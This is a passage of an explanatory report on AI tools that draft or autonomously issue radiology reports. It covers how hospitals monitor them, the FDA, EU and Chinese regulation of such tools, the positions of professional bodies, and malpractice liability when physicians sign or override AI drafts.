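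A hospital that rereads only a sample of the radiographs the AI clears can detect a breakdown but not a slow decline. Suppose the AI clears 4,000 radiographs a year and a radiologist rereads 400 of them. If the miss rate jumps to 1%, the year's sample has a 98% chance of containing at least one miss. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the sample will contain fewer than one miss on average, too few to reveal the change.

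Daily figures that need no rereading can fill part of the gap. If the AI normally clears 17% of radiographs but clears 25% in the week after the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, the hospital can return to reading every radiograph until it finds out what changed. Vara's similar monitoring system sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in the mammography equipment along with daily signs of performance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The hospital should repeat the silent trial after a software update or a change in threshold, since the 3,000 radiographs tested only the old version.

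## Who may issue a report, and who answers for its errors?

Even an AI that passes every test can issue reports only where the law allows it. As of early December 2026, American hospitals cannot buy software that drafts chest radiograph reports from the image, while European regulators have certified products that issue some normal reports without a radiologist. In China, only people may sign reports.

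### Drafting tools in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Companies usually sell such software under a 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA doesn't appear to have cleared any tool that writes a chest radiograph report from the image.

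Three developers instead hold a breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to promising devices for serious conditions. Cognita, owned by Radiology Partners, received one in March 2026, Aidoc in June for First Read, and Harrison.ai at the end of November. Palmer explains that a designation brings regular contact with the agency, priority in review and sometimes a more flexible trial design. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that it shortens each development cycle from months to weeks. A designation doesn't allow a company to sell its device, and the FDA rarely explains why a product qualified. By the company's count in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of designated devices have reached the market with FDA authorisation.

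A designation can also cover far fewer findings than the product is meant to. Reuter (2026) reports in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that Aidoc wants First Read to draft text on more than 100 findings, but the designation is for four life-threatening ones, according to Aidoc (2026).

The developers' own figures are encouraging but limited. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports an 18% gain in reading efficiency, based on Cognita's internal data. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study. It also reports that, across 14 findings that call for prompt action, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The 63% figure bears directly on safety, but it doesn't count the false findings that the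 drafts added or the true ones they missed.

Hospitals already run patients' radiographs through these tools, because they can use an unauthorised device in research that an ethics board has approved. Radiology Partners and several Aidoc customers work this way, and in June Hartford HealthCare was preparing to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. First Read reports did better than unassisted ones in the blinded comparison, but no hospital can buy the product yet.

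Hospitals can already buy software that drafts breast ultrasound reports. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a tool from DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging chain RadNet, and the clearance was announced on 30 July (Imaging Technology News, *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance*, 2026). According to Healthcare Dive, the tool locates a suspicious lesion, describes features such as its shape and margin, and generates a report with findings and an impression, while the radiologist keeps control of the final assessment. In the company's study of 16 radiologists, the tool raised sensitivity for cancer by 8% and cut interpretation time by 37%. DeepHealth has not published the full results.

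Two months after that clearance, MedTech Dive still reported that no marketed device used generative AI in a regulated way. The ultrasound tool presumably fills in a fixed set of descriptions instead of composing free text, which would make it much easier to test.

DeepHealth also won clearance in September for a chest radiograph product that detects and marks suspected abnormalities but does not draft reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The same kind of model can underlie both a cleared detector and an uncleared report writer, so the obstacle to clearance is the breadth of the output.

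Software that does not analyze the image itself faces lighter regulation. On 6 January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on decision-support software, a change Carey explains with help from Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. A program may now take a radiologist's written findings and propose a summary, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, without counting as a medical device. Under the 2022 version, that recommendation would have made the program subject to regulation.

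The exemption has four conditions. The software must not process or analyse a medical image, must work on medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let that professional check the basis for its advice. The guidance is not binding. Lotter warns that an exempt program can still give a wrong recommendation that the physician doesn't catch. In practice, the FDA has made Rajpurkar and Topol's physician-first arrangement the easiest to introduce. In that arrangement, the radiologist makes the findings and the AI writes the impression.

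### Testing a tool that can mention anything

The FDA's usual method suits software that detects a specific finding. The company picks the finding, collects radiographs with and without it, and measures the software's sensitivity and specificity. This method fails in two places when the software writes reports.

False alarms add up across findings. Suppose a tool looks for 100 findings and has a specificity of 99% for each. If its errors are independent, a healthy patient's report has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no false findings. To raise that chance to 95%, the tool needs a specificity of about 99.95% on every finding. Real errors cluster, so the required specificity is somewhat lower. Still, this accumulation of false alarms is why Sham Sokka, DeepHealth's chief operating officer, told Palmer that report generation has to be highly specific as well as sensitive.

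A company can test for false alarms on all 100 findings with one large set of healthy patients, because each radiograph is a negative case for every finding. Testing for omissions requires patients who have each finding. Collecting 100 urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces would take about 300,000 radiographs at the rate Northwestern saw them, and many findings are rarer. The details a draft gives about each finding need testing too. Cognita's chief executive called testing every finding infeasible.

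On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the paper's central idea as a competency-based approach. Examining boards similarly judge radiologists on a sample of cases, not on every disease. But a model's skill seems to transfer less reliably than a person's, as MedVersa's uneven results across American hospitals suggest.

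The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). For drafted reports, that monitoring would need better evidence than addenda, which are too rare to reveal much.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

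### Europe and China

European regulators have gone further for normal examinations. A manufacturer there needs a CE certificate under the Medical Device Regulation. Oxipit obtained one in 2022 for ChestLink, whose accuracy is covered above, to report normal chest radiographs without a radiologist. Vara obtained one in September 2026 to do the same for mammograms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the AI may close only clearly normal examinations in organised screening programmes, not those of women with symptoms, and that at least one radiologist must read everything else. Constantin also notes that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use.

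A CE certificate lets a company sell a product for a stated purpose. It doesn't oblige a hospital to use the product that way, and it doesn't override local rules that require a physician.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices, so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The oversight measures scale with the system's risk and autonomy. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't on its face require a physician to read every radiograph. A hospital that checks a sample of the AI's normal reports and can switch the system off might well comply.

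Medical device makers don't have to meet the duty yet. The Act originally set a deadline of August 2027 for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

The Chinese health ministry's 2010 standards for medical records list the reporting person's signature or seal among the contents of an examination report. China's 2022 trial rules for online healthcare forbid AI software from replacing physicians in providing care and ban automatically generated prescriptions. Those rules govern internet consultations, and China seems to have no national rule specifically for AI-drafted radiology reports. On this basis, a senior physician in Wuhan could probably sign an AI draft that no junior physician had seen, but the hospital could not send it out unsigned.

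### What the professional bodies want

In June 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations. In their letter, summarised in Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that algorithms often perform poorly on patients and equipment unlike those they were trained on, and that there was no dependable way to monitor performance over time. They also said that an AI that replaces a physician should match the physician's use of context and notice secondary findings, and they judged that level of safety to be "a long way off".

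The letter made an exception for AI that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in scans that doctors ordered for another reason. This software could send its results to the patient's care team by itself. The distinction makes sense because a patient whose disease the software misses is no worse off than without it, whereas an AI that clears a radiograph takes away a reading the patient would otherwise have had.

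Six years later, the ACR has moved from asking for a pause to writing rules for use. It announced that its council had approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, developed with SIIM, at its 2026 annual meeting. The parameter covers generative tools that the FDA doesn't regulate, including models hospitals build themselves, and suggests extra safeguards such as review by an ethics board.

The ACR has barely changed its position on autonomous reporting. In the parameter, it recommends against sending out or permanently storing AI output until a physician has incorporated it into the normal report. It also wants AI used only by people qualified to interpret the images without it.

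The College's stance has a weak point, which shows in its February 2026 letter to the FDA about a manufacturer's request to exempt some detection and triage tools from premarket review. The ACR (2026) insisted on qualified users and on AI that augments expert judgement. But it suggested that, if such users were guaranteed, the FDA could stop requiring proof that a tool improves readers' performance and assess only the software's standalone accuracy. This assumes that qualified readers handle AI output well. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists less accurate, is good evidence that they often don't.

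The College is also launching an accreditation programme that will examine how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists has asked its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

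The bluntest opposition comes from Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system* reports that he is ready to replace some radiologists with AI once regulation permits. He cites the rising cost of radiologists and the growing use of AI on mammograms and X-rays. *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment".

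Doctors Council, the physicians' union at his hospitals, objected. It supports technology that strengthens physicians' judgement and opposes using it as a substitute, especially in hospitals that serve poorer communities (Doctors Council, 2026). The evidence partly supports Katz. It offers some support for reporting the clearest normal chest radiographs without a radiologist, but not abnormal ones.

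American developers of drafting tools ask for less than Katz does. Aidoc, Cognita and Harrison.ai all present their products as tools that draft reports for a radiologist to approve. Their main argument is that there are too few radiologists. That is a reason to help radiologists work faster, but it would be a reason to issue reports without them only if checking drafts saved too little time.

### When the physician signs a wrong draft

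The physician who signs the report is the most exposed to liability. Signing an AI draft that misses a pneumothorax is legally much like signing a junior's draft with the same error, and "the software wrote it" is a poor defence for someone whose job was to check it. The ACR's parameter holds both practices and their physicians responsible and liable for the care they give. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* treats the phrase "physician-in-the-loop" as a reminder that diagnostic liability stays with the radiologist.

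An American malpractice case depends on whether the physician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. The ACR states that its parameters don't set that standard and cautions against using them in court. Courts have differed on this. An ACR footnote cites an Iowa ruling in which the court refused to treat an ACR standard as a national rule, and an Arizona opinion in which a judge found such guidelines useful in determining a physician's duty to the patient. A lawyer could therefore try to use the parameter against a radiologist who signed drafts from a tool without knowing its limits.

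The direct-to-senior workflow concentrates this exposure, because no junior's name stands on the report beside the senior's.

Some of the liability could move to the developer. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient won't have to prove that the developer was negligent, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Proving a defect may still be hard when a physician approved the draft, because the developer can argue that the physician should have caught the error.

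### When the physician overrides a correct draft

The Singapore study found that radiologists commonly delete true findings from AI drafts. If the hospital stores the original drafts, a patient's lawyer can show a jury each deletion that proves wrong.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people judge radiologists more harshly for missing something the AI detected. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. About 73% sided with the patient when the AI had detected the brain bleed, against 50% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Participants were not reliably more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake than when the radiologist had used no AI. Telling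 participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which about 2,000 adults judged a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the physician less liable for accepting AI advice to provide standard care, but rejecting advice to provide unusual care did not similarly reduce the liability they assigned.

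These participants read a few paragraphs alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts of verdicts. The direction of the result is still plausible, partly because of which cases reach court. When Northwell's radiologists disagreed with the software about a pulmonary embolism, they were usually right, and patients don't sue over those cases. A jury would see a case in which the software was right and the physician ignored it.

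If radiologists expect to be judged this way, the safe course for them personally is to leave the AI's findings in the report, true or false. That would add needless follow-up scans and weaken the review that the assistant role depends on. A hospital can counter this by recording the AI's local false-alarm rate, since that information made the mock jurors more lenient, and by letting radiologists briefly note why they removed a finding. Under the parameter, practices should already consider whether reports should mention the AI's output and any disagreement with it, which some American states may require.

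### When no physician saw the case

An autonomous report has no signer to hold responsible for its errors. The hospital chose the software, the threshold and the patients, and decided how many cleared radiographs to reread, so a claim would probably go to the hospital first and the developer second. An ordering doctor who relied on a normal report to send a breathless patient home might also have to defend that decision.

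How courts will divide the blame is largely unsettled, and the ACR lists unclear malpractice liability among the problems with image models that produce a whole report. In its February letter, the College warned that lighter premarket review would shift the work of proving that tools are safe onto hospitals, which receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI. Large centres could perhaps absorb the cost, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.
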